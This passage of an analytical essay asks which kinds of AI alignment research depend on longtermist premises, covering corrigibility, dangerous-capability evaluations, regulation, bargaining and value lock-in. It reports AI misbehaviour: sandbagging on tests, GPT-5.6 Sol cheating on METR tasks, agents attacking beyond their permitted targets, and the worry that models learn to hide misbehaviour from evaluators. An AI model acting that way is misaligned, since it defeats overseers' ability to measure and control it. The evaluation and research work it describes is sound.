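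Thornley's proposal might reduce the conflict. If harming someone means frustrating their preferences, shutting down an agent with no preference about when it stops would do little harm. But many people think death is bad because it takes away a good future, whether or not the victim minds. On that view, shutdown would still harm an agent trained not to care about it. A rights theorist who took AI moral status seriously might find such training as troubling as raising a servant never to want freedom.

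### What survives without longtermism

The table considers a longtermist who funds work on corrigibility so that people can stop a system before it takes control.

| Part | The longtermist funder's version | Present-generation view | Rights-based view | Sceptical view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | The theorems and the gridworld results | Stands | Stands | Stands |
| Motivation | A capable system might resist correction | Stands | Stands | Changes target |
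| Priority | Above most other causes | Less weight | Stands for developers | Less weight |
| Success criterion | No system ever resists, and no group can lock in its values | Changes target | Changes target | Changes target |

The findings are again proofs and counts, so they don't depend on longtermist premises. The motivation doesn't depend on them either, for anyone who expects AI systems to be able to take control soon. Someone who doubts that would want off switches for faulty products and would judge them by how quickly and reliably they work.

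That difference matters most in deciding how much priority to give this work. An ordinary circuit breaker is enough for a machine that never tries to keep itself on, so someone who doubts that AI systems will resist shutdown has little reason to fund theorems about agents that would. Someone who gives moral weight only to people alive today would fund the theory if they expected such agents within their lifetime. On a rights-based view, developers have a duty to do this work, like other safety research, before they release any system that might resist shutdown.

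Each view also implies its own standard of success. A funder focused on the present generation might accept a small chance that a system resists correction or shutdown, if waiting for a better design would lead to more deaths. A sceptic would accept a failure rate like that of a good emergency brake. A rights theorist could reject even a system that always stops on command, if the people living under it had no say in who gives the commands.

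## Testing models for dangerous abilities and behaviour

An off switch as reliable as a good emergency brake may be enough for a model that only writes payroll software, but not for one that can break into the computers controlling the switch. Developers run evaluations to find out which kind of model they have. A result matters only if they have decided in advance what it would change.

### How a test result becomes a decision

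The process usually has five stages:

1. Someone writes a *threat model*, an account of who could cause what harm and how. One example is a criminal with little training who uses an AI model to shut down a water company.
2. Researchers build tasks that stand in for the hardest steps, such as taking over a simulated network.
3. The developer sets a threshold, the level of performance at which the threat becomes credible.
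4. The developer ties a safeguard to the threshold, such as blocking certain requests or limiting who can use the model.
5. If the model stays below the threshold, the developer concludes that it cannot do the harm and releases it without the safeguard.

The last stage is to infer that a model lacks an ability because it didn't show it in testing, and this inference can be wrong. If a model fails a task 30 times out of 30, its true success rate could still be nearly 10%. At that rate, an attacker with 20 tries would have almost a nine in ten chance of succeeding at least once. The testers may also have used poor prompts or tools, or the model may have failed on purpose.

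Sometimes the tests are too easy to establish any limit. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper bound on the model's abilities. METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. This judgment is sensible, but it could not be made from the scores alone. It rested partly on past trends, information from Anthropic, and METR's observation that the model chose poor measures of success in an open-ended task.

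In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument about automated research and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey about use of its model, but METR considered the survey too small and coarse to reveal much about the risk. METR also pointed out that AI might speed up research substantially before it could automate all of it, and that a threshold set at full automation would miss this danger.

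### A biological test and a cyber test

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, the safety report published with the model in May 2025, describes a test that led to a safeguard. The concern was that a person with basic scientific training could use the model to acquire a biological weapon. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring one. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had a version of the model without safeguards scored 63%.

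Anthropic had estimated that a fivefold improvement would add significant risk, and that an improvement of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable. The measured improvement was below 2.8 times, but each average score had a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. If the true scores were 12% and 76%, the improvement would be more than sixfold. Anthropic decided it could not rule out the danger, and released the model with stronger security and filters for dangerous biological requests.

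Cyber tests are easier to score because a simulated break-in either works or fails. In the Mythos 5 system card of June 2026, Anthropic called the model the most capable it had evaluated on cyber tasks. It added that Mythos 5 was only modestly better than its predecessor, Claude Mythos Preview, at skills such as exploiting flaws. CyScenarioBench, a test from the security firm Irregular, requires a model to carry out an attack from start to finish. Mythos 5 completed 36.7% of its runs, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for the older Claude Opus 4.8.

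### Measuring how long a task a model can finish

METR's "time horizon" is the best-known general measure of what AI agents can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it is expected to complete in half of its attempts. Length means how long the task takes a skilled person, so it measures difficulty. The model itself usually works several times faster.

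METR hires professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>β</sup>)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The same curve gives an 80% horizon. The table shows figures from METR's data file, as Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reported them in October 2026.

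| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (April 2026) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours |

For the early Mythos Preview, the two horizons imply a β of about 0.8, so the curve predicts that the model would fail about 9% of one-hour tasks. Which horizon matters depends on the threat. A hacker can keep trying until an attack works, so even a success rate below 50% is worrying. A hospital that wants to rely on the model needs a rate far above 80%.

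The 50% horizon has doubled about every 129 days in recent years. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that this rate changed by less than 10% under other reasonable ways of handling the human times. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a consistent error in the human times could more than double or halve them. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although each is a tenfold increase.

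METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and only 5 of its 228 tasks are that long. Cheating also makes the measurements less reliable. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. The model's horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR discarded those runs, and over 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR did not trust any of these figures, and concluded from other scores and the general trend that the model was below OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI that improves itself.

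In November METR published a broader set of results, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are also getting harder to measure. The new tasks are longer and more open-ended. Naam (2026) objects in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that even a correct benchmark figure is a poor guide to real work. By his calculation, extrapolations of METR's results give 80% horizons 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed in its own research, and 41 times as long as Google's. Real projects are messier than METR's self-contained tasks, a limit METR itself emphasises.

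### When a good result is worrying

Some evaluations measure what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, while the later GPT-6 Astra never did.

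A score of zero may mean that a model behaves better, or that it has become better at hiding its misbehaviour. In its June report on Sol, METR found it reassuring that the model misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. It added that it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks that outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right by testing a model before release, and need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

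### Deaths, dollars and future generations

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which contains the "Critical" threshold, is meant to prevent severe harm. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Lawmakers have set lower figures for severe harm or have not set any.

| Text | Deaths or serious injuries | Damage | Harms covered |
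|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Expert help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks and serious crimes by a model without meaningful human oversight; a model escaping control |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Much the same |
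| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025 | No figure | No figure | The same kinds of weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation of many people or of important decision-makers |

Under California's law, either the number of casualties or the amount of damage can be enough to make a risk "catastrophic". New York's legislature first passed a version of its bill with a threshold of 100 casualties, then amended it to follow California's definition. The EU code is voluntary, but companies can sign it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Under all three texts, developers write their own capability thresholds and must explain them.

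None of the three mentions future generations. The EU code comes closest by asking companies to consider whether a harm would be difficult or impossible to reverse. That would matter to a longtermist, but also to anyone who expects to be affected by the harm in their own lifetime.

The figures would also be a strange choice for a longtermist. On Greaves and MacAskill's reasoning, an accident that kills 51 people and one that kills everyone differ enormously, but both exceed California's limit. Someone who cares only about the people in the accident could defend that limit. The list of harms would still suit a longtermist, since it includes engineered pandemics and loss of control.

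Strict contractualists would question counting victims, because the fifty-first victim has no stronger complaint than the first. California's definition also covers only harm from a single incident. If a chatbot contributed to the suicides of 60 teenagers in different towns, their deaths would not count as a catastrophe under the law. The EU is stricter, since one death can be a "serious incident" that a developer must report.

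American regulators can investigate such cases under much older law. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating possible violations of consumer protection law. The agency reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. According to Axios, it later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

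The commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A company that exaggerates its safety testing may be deceiving its customers, whether or not anyone is hurt. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. This standard weighs harm against benefit and protects people who had no real choice, and a sceptic about AI takeover can accept all of it. It offers little to someone whose main worry is extinction, because consumers could not complain after an extinction.

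### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview was too good at hacking for general release. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access to the model so that they could find and fix flaws in important software, and offered up to $100 million in credits to pay for the work.

The UK AI Security Institute also tested the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes continued improvement on isolated hacking puzzles and significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. But the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems, as Quinn wrote for the technology site Digit.

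Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and distinguished finding a flaw in software from writing an exploit, the code that takes advantage of the flaw. On an index of about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of them about exploits, Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months.

The evidence on finding flaws was weaker. Among 21 notable organisations, reports of serious flaws exceeded the 2025 level by 142% in April and 262% in May. This might be because the model was better, or because Glasswing paid for far more searching. In curl, heavily checked software that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that the new model's advantage was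 probably fewer false alarms and more accurate ratings of how serious flaws were.

Epoch AI's findings support the restriction, though for a narrower reason than Anthropic gave. An attacker must be able to find flaws and turn them into working attacks. If older models could already find many flaws, a model that quickly does the second step leaves defenders less time to release fixes, which makes a head start more useful to them.

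The case for the restriction does not depend on the far future. Anthropic wanted to protect software that hospitals, banks and ordinary people already use, and someone who thinks AI takeover is impossible could have made the same decision. A rights theorist might ask why Anthropic got to choose which organisations to protect first, although fixing widely shared software also protects a small clinic that was not invited. A longtermist would probably have worried more about a similar jump in biological capabilities, since few cyberattacks could end humanity.

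### Testing the model together with its users

A companion chatbot could pass every test for weapons and hacking and still leave a lonely teenager more isolated. Sociotechnical evaluation examines a model together with the people and institutions that use it. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger et al., 2023) distinguishes three levels: what the model can produce, what happens when people use it, and its wider effects on society. The paper found that most existing evaluations covered only the first level.

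In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a study at the second level, Fang and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks and assigned them different voices and topics. People who chose to use it for longer reported more loneliness and more emotional dependence on it. A test without users could not have detected this pattern. The study does not establish whether longer use was the cause, because lonely people may simply use chatbots more.

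Bias is also hard to reduce to one score. Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, compared a Google language model's answers with the World Values Survey, which asks the same questions in many countries. The model's answers on objecting to homosexual neighbours were closest to those from Russia and Vietnam and furthest from those from the Netherlands. Small changes in a question's wording could produce quite different answers. Johnson argues that benchmarks partly shape what a model appears to be, and recommends reporting the whole spread of answers rather than a single verdict.

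Regulators have already responded to harm to children. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to young users.

Capability tests miss harms that build up gradually across many people from behaviour the developer allows. Studies of users can catch these harms, but they miss dangerous abilities that nobody has used yet, such as the ability to help build a weapon. They are also slow, and a developer may have replaced the model by the time the results arrive.

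### Who does the testing

Developers do most of the testing on their own models. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations since March 2023, 12 of them in partnership with the developer. The other three were of Chinese models that anyone can download. METR accepts no payment for this work, but it needs access, and companies have attached conditions. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report on GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic could review and edit the text when METR (2026) summarised its tests of Claude Mythos 5.2.

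Both companies have since given outside evaluators more access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI named four organisations that would work inside the company: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

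METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much the public gains from this access. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could disclose which findings depended on the missing evidence, but readers still have to trust its judgment instead of checking it. Bank examiners, by contrast, get their access by law, and a bank cannot withdraw it.

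None of these arrangements includes the people who bear the risk. The organisations OpenAI chose specialise in model behaviour, dangerous abilities and interpretability. A rights theorist would want some assessors to answer to patients, parents or the public, and to study harms other than those the company selected.

### The verdict on each part

The table considers a longtermist who funds evaluations so that nobody releases a system capable of ending humanity or taking control.

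| Part | The longtermist funder's version | Present-generation view | Rights-based view | Sceptical view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | The measured success rates | Stands | Stands | Stands |
| Motivation | A model might take control or help someone cause extinction | Stands | Stands | Changes target |
| Priority | Tests for pandemics, loss of control and automated research first | Less weight | Changes target | Changes target |
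| Success criterion | No model with such abilities goes unnoticed | Changes target | Changes target | Changes target |

The findings do not depend on a reader's moral view. For example, each of METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol is correct under the scoring rule that produced it.

The reason for testing models for dangerous abilities doesn't depend on longtermist premises, since an engineered pandemic could kill people alive today. Someone who doubts that AI will take over would still test whether models could give criminals useful help.

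The order in which researchers build tests depends more on moral and factual premises. Good tests are scarce, and people still have to design them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report in *MIT Technology Review*, says that METR's staff judged none of the evaluations designed by AI models to be useful. Time spent on a test for one danger is therefore time that could have gone to another. Every view supports biological and cyber tests, since such attacks would kill or rob people now. The case for testing whether AI can automate AI research depends more on a forecast, because automated research injures nobody by itself and matters mainly if it leads quickly to systems that people cannot control. None of the three legal texts lists automated research as a harm in its own right. A rights theorist would give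 tests for harm to children higher priority, since children cannot consent to the risk and some already face it.

The choice of threshold depends most on the moral view. Suppose a model adds a one-in-100,000 yearly chance of a pandemic that kills ten million people, which is 100 expected deaths a year. Someone who counts only people alive today could accept this if the model's medical uses saved more than 100 people a year. A longtermist might set the threshold far lower if such a pandemic could grow into one that ends humanity. A rights theorist would ask whether the people exposed to the pandemic are the ones who would get the medicine. A sceptic would question the one-in-100,000 estimate, since no current test can measure a risk that small.

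## Alignment research that needs the far future

Oversight, interpretability, corrigibility and evaluations help people who use AI today. Other alignment research is harder to justify by its present benefits, because it concerns superintelligent systems, the values humanity might hold after centuries of thought, or who should own distant stars. Much of its support comes from longtermists, so it seems the most likely to fail the four-part test.

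### An agenda about extinction

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) describes 29 research directions that might help humanity survive advanced AI. Critch and Krueger use "existential" to refer to human extinction, which is narrower than Bostrom's definition, the permanent loss of humanity's potential. They chose extinction because it is fairly concrete and nearly everyone agrees that it matters. They say they are not arguing for existential safety as an overriding moral priority.

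Critch and Krueger's central idea is "prepotent" AI, which would change the world at least as much as humanity has and which no group of people could stop. It need not be superintelligent, since a system that copied itself fast enough might qualify, much as a virus can kill an animal without being intelligent. People need air, water and food within narrow limits, while machines can work in space or under the sea. They therefore expect that an unstoppable change to the Earth would probably kill everyone unless the AI's makers took great care.

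This motivation rests on a forecast about AI and does not need longtermism, because extinction this century would kill people who are alive now or soon will be. The success criterion is stranger, because Critch and Krueger call a prepotent system misaligned only if the human species could not survive it. A system that killed 99% of people, or kept everyone in permanent servitude, would not count as misaligned. Someone who counts only the living would find the first outcome almost as bad as extinction, and a rights theorist would reject both. Critch and Krueger chose this definition of misalignment for clarity, but anyone who adopts their agenda for other reasons should broaden it.

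A sceptic of longtermism could still support much of Critch and Krueger's list of research topics, including transparency, preference learning and systems that report accurately how confident they are. Critch and Krueger expect researchers to pursue many of these topics for reasons unrelated to the far future. They also want to know which safety methods will still work on much stronger systems, and a sceptic has little reason to fund that research.

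### Threats and astronomical suffering

Some longtermists worry less about extinction than about "s-risks", which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. For example, an AI could threaten to create vast numbers of suffering digital minds unless a rival AI that cares about welfare gives up resources. If the rival refuses and the first AI carries out the threat, the result could be worse than extinction.

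According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a defence against threats in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it a "surrogate goal" the following year. Suppose Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob can have his AI agent care as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success, and if the agent refuses, Bob loses nothing.

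Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tried to give language models a surrogate goal. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money, and checked whether a model gave in to both equally often. Explaining the idea in a prompt worked poorly. Fine-tuning worked well, and so did a method that used three separate prompts to detect the money-burning threat, translate it into the ordinary one, and respond to the translation. The three-prompt method had the fewest side effects on other decisions. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3, so the figures are a poor guide to current agents.

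Surrogate goals are one kind of *safe Pareto improvement*, a change to how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off, however they would otherwise have bargained. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) gives the example of two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each appoints a representative, who either sends the army to demand the desert or yields it.

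| | Bobbesia demands | Bobbesia yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Aliceland demands** | −3, −3 (war) | 2, 0 |
| **Aliceland yields** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The two governments can tell their representatives to leave the armies at home, but to choose as if each country would still lose 3 when their demands conflict. The representatives then weigh the same payoffs as before, so they should make the same choices. But if both demand the desert, there is no war and each country actually gets 1. Each government gives this instruction only if the other does too, since otherwise one could send its army against an undefended neighbour.

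If each representative would demand the desert a quarter of the time, war would break out in one case out of 16. The new instructions would raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. The governments do not need to know or agree on that probability, because the new instructions help both countries whenever they change the outcome.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) also lets the parties pay each other, and finds that this makes such improvements considerably more common and larger in randomly generated games. The remaining difficulties are mostly about incentives. *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni) notes that an agent may make tougher demands once it expects failure to be harmless, and that the parties may disagree about which improvement to adopt. Early AIs could also rule the method out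 by committing too soon. For example, two of them might each bind a successor to demand 60% of the same resource before either learns what the other has done.

The mathematics of bargaining does not depend on premises about the far future. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) cites disputes over climate change, nuclear proliferation and military force as reasons to study bargaining. The case based on s-risk, the risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, also depends on assuming an enormous future population, adding up suffering across it, and forecasting that powerful AIs will make threats when they bargain.

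A funder who counts only the living would drop work on threats against digital minds that nobody can yet create, but would keep work on military and commercial agents. A sceptic would keep only the commercial part. On a rights-based view, a hostage or bystander who would suffer if someone carried out a threat may have the strongest complaint, and surrogate goals protect that person. But surrogate goals leave Alice's chance of extorting Bob unchanged, so a rights theorist would also want laws against extortion.

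### What humanity would want on reflection

A superintelligent system might carry out its goals so thoroughly that its designers would have only one chance to choose them. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, suggested giving it the goal of doing what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be. He called this *coherent extrapolated volition*. For example, if Fred asks for box A because he believes it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, a system that followed his extrapolated wish would give him box B. "Coherent" means the system acts where people's extrapolated wishes agree and holds back where they conflict.

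Yudkowsky's "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" proposes extrapolating from people who are alive now. Future people would matter to the extent that the living, on reflection, would want them to. The proposal depends less on a longtermist premise than on a forecast that one system will become powerful enough for its initial goals to determine everything that follows. If power stays spread among many systems that people can correct, nobody has to specify ideal values in advance.

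A funder who cares only about people alive today could therefore keep funding the project if they accept the forecast. One who doubts the forecast would keep very little, because coherent extrapolated volition is a proposal and includes no measurements that would be useful for something else. A rights theorist would object that predicting someone's consent is different from obtaining it, since a surgeon still has to ask a patient who would certainly agree if she understood the operation.

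Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed a *long reflection*, in which humanity would first reduce existential risk to a very low level, then spend a long time, perhaps centuries, working out for itself what kind of future is best before doing anything irreversible. This proposal depends on the future being very large and on today's choices having lasting effects. If 10<sup>24</sup> lives are at stake, a mistake about values is far worse than a few centuries of delay.

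People alive today would lose out during a long reflection and, with ordinary lifespans, would die before it ended. Someone who expected to live for 1,400 years would have a personal stake in getting the answer right. People today would lose almost nothing if only the settlement of other stars were postponed, but postponing a cure for ageing could lead to tens of millions of deaths a year.

Other funders could still support research that helps people reflect now. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) describes "value collapse", in which an AI assistant gradually draws its user away from a rich set of values towards thin goals that are easy to optimise. One remedy it considers is an assistant that shows users its model of their values so they can inspect and dispute it. Researchers still need a reliable way to tell help with moral reflection from subtle manipulation.

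### Values that nobody can change later

A long reflection would achieve nothing if someone had already fixed the outcome. Value lock-in happens when everyone with power comes to hold values from a narrow range and is very unlikely ever to leave it. Past regimes changed because rulers died, successors disagreed and supporters lost faith. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), part of the research group's "Better Futures" series, explains how a dominant power could use AI to avoid all three:

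1. It trains an AI to understand a constitution and to want to enforce it.
2. It gives that AI authority over military and police systems, which obey the constitution and stop anyone from building rivals.
3. It stores copies of the AI in many places.
4. It regularly reloads the original to check that later versions still have the same goals.

A regime would not need all of this at the start. If it could secure power for ten years, it might use that time to secure the next twenty, then the next forty.

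The premise here is that the effects of present actions can persist into the far future. Many longtermists doubt that anything short of extinction has predictable effects over millions of years. Forethought replies that the longtermist case against AI takeover has the same weakness. AIs that replaced humanity would probably build their own civilisation, so takeover is worse in the long run only if that civilisation would be worse than a human one. Forethought argues that someone who feels able to judge that has no obvious reason to refuse to compare a future dominated by the United States with one dominated by China. This is a good argument for consistency, but a doubter could respond by becoming less sure that takeover is worse in the long run.

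A permanent dictatorship would oppress living people first, so a present-generation funder and a rights theorist would both fund efforts to prevent one. They might disagree with longtermists about a lasting regime that governed well, such as a liberal constitution that AI enforced forever. People alive today could be content under it, but a longtermist might still oppose it because today's liberals may be making moral mistakes that their descendants would otherwise correct.

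Researchers also study lock-in on the scale of a single user. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, built a mathematical model of people whose personal assistants learn their values and then influence them. The assistant's picture of its user is always slightly out of date, so it pulls the user towards the past. Leaving aside friends' influence and random changes, and assuming that circumstances change steadily, their equations imply that a user's values trail behind by

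(v / w) × (1 + α/λ)

Here v is how fast circumstances change, w is how fast people learn from experience, α is the assistant's influence, and λ is how fast it updates its picture of the user. If α is 0.2 and λ is 0.1, users lag three times as far behind their circumstances as they would without an assistant. They may not notice, because in the model people trust an assistant that agrees with them, even when both are out of date.

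The study uses a model rather than observations of real users, and it assumes that some set of values suits each period best. Tomašev and his colleagues at Google DeepMind acknowledge that resisting social change can be morally necessary. They are concerned with people who use assistants, so every rival view could support the work, including a sceptical one.

### Better futures

The main argument of the "Better Futures" series is that longtermists have concentrated too much on survival. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) treats the expected value of the future as a product:

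value ≈ S × F

S is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century. F is how good the future will be if humanity avoids that loss, as a share of the best it could realistically be. Suppose S is 80% and F is 10%. Raising S by one percentage point adds 0.01 × 0.10, or 0.001, to their product. Raising F by one percentage point adds 0.80 × 0.01, or 0.008, which is eight times as much.

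Forethought adds that people who prevent a catastrophe probably live in a badly run world. For example, if half of possible worlds are well run (an F of 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe) and half are badly run (an F of 1% and a 38% risk), someone who averts a catastrophe is 95% likely to be in a badly run world. The expected F of the future they save is therefore 1.9% instead of 10%.

These inputs are judgments, and Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* concedes that the argument depends on F being further below its maximum than S is. If most surviving societies would come close to the best possible future, survival would deserve priority.

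The formula depends on longtermism more than anything else in this area of research does. It leaves out all value before 2100, on the assumption that almost everything at stake comes later. It also relies on aggregation. If value grows with the number of happy lives, a just and prosperous world that never leaves the solar system might score close to zero, though a rights theorist could call that world a complete success. Without those premises, the comparison between S and F fails.

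The practical proposals depend less on longtermist premises. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* says that some of them may be good from a short-term perspective and others may not. The table sorts the six priorities listed in Forethought's *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* (AGI is AI that can do most of what people can).

| Priority | Present-generation funder | Rights-based funder | Sceptical funder |
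|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing autocracy after AGI | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps limits on how governments use today's AI |
| Governing projects that build superintelligence | Keeps, if they may succeed soon | Keeps, and adds public consent | Drops |
| Governing deep space | Drops | Mostly drops | Drops |
| Choosing AI systems' values and character | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps for current products |
| Rights for AI systems | Keeps for existing AIs, if they can be harmed | Keeps, if AIs have moral status | Keeps, if today's AIs can be harmed |
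| AI that helps people reason and cooperate | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps |

### Agents that rewrite themselves

Some early alignment theorists were looking for an agent that could rewrite itself repeatedly without losing its original goals. Forethought fears that people will one day edit their own minds to similar effect, as when a zealot makes his faith immune to evidence.

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the main obstacle in 2013. Suppose an agent takes an action only if it can prove the action is safe. Before building a successor that follows the same rule, it must prove that whatever the successor proves is true. But by Löb's theorem, a consistent mathematical system can prove "if X is provable in this system, then X is true" only when it can already prove X. The agent therefore cannot give general approval to a successor that reasons with the same axioms. It can approve one with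 weaker axioms, but that successor can only approve something weaker still, so starting 100 levels above the weakest axioms allows at most 100 rewrites. Later researchers found partial solutions, including reasoners that assign probabilities to mathematical claims instead of requiring proof.

Löb's theorem is true regardless of anyone's values, but the case for working on the Löbian obstacle depends on a forecast that AI systems will redesign themselves many times with little human checking. If each rewrite has a 0.1% chance of corrupting the system's goals, the chance of corruption after 1,000 rewrites is 63%. If those rewrites happened within a year, they would endanger people alive today, so even someone who cares only about those people would want the theory. If they took a million years, only people who care about the far future would want it.

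The longtermist case for the theory also depends on forecasting the right kind of system. Today's models are trained networks that do not prove theorems about their successors, and developers can test each new version. A longtermist who expects this to continue may therefore have little use for the theory, and a sceptic would rely only on the tests. Success would also pose a danger from a longtermist point of view, because a method that keeps an AI's goals stable forever would help a dictator enforce a permanent constitution.

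### Why longtermists expect to pay alone

Longtermists argue that they should fund these topics because hardly anyone else will. Critch and Krueger quote a weaker version from Jason Matheny, who called extinction risk a market failure because no individual benefits noticeably from paying to reduce it. But the same is true of flood defences, which governments build with taxes because the people who benefit are alive and want them.

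Forethought makes a stronger version of this argument. People will pay to protect their own lives, so governments may spend more on survival as the danger becomes clearer. There is no comparable demand for using other solar systems wisely, because doing so, like building refuges, would barely benefit anyone alive today. Forethought guesses that work on flourishing is 10 to 100 times as neglected as work on survival. A longtermist with a limited budget might therefore leave work on preventing AI takeover to other funders.

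The same indifference could make the work harder. As Forethought acknowledges, warning people about a danger to their lives is easier than making them care about something new, and some people would oppose measures such as rights for AI. A laboratory can fund alignment research by itself, but rules for space need international agreement. Early work may also be wasted if much more capable AI systems later redo it. Forethought thinks that if its case fails, these difficulties are probably the reason.

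Some topics are also more neglected than others. Researchers at Google DeepMind already model how AI assistants could lock in people's values, and governments have their own reasons to study how military AIs would bargain. The argument from neglect is much more convincing for deep space and for threats against digital minds.
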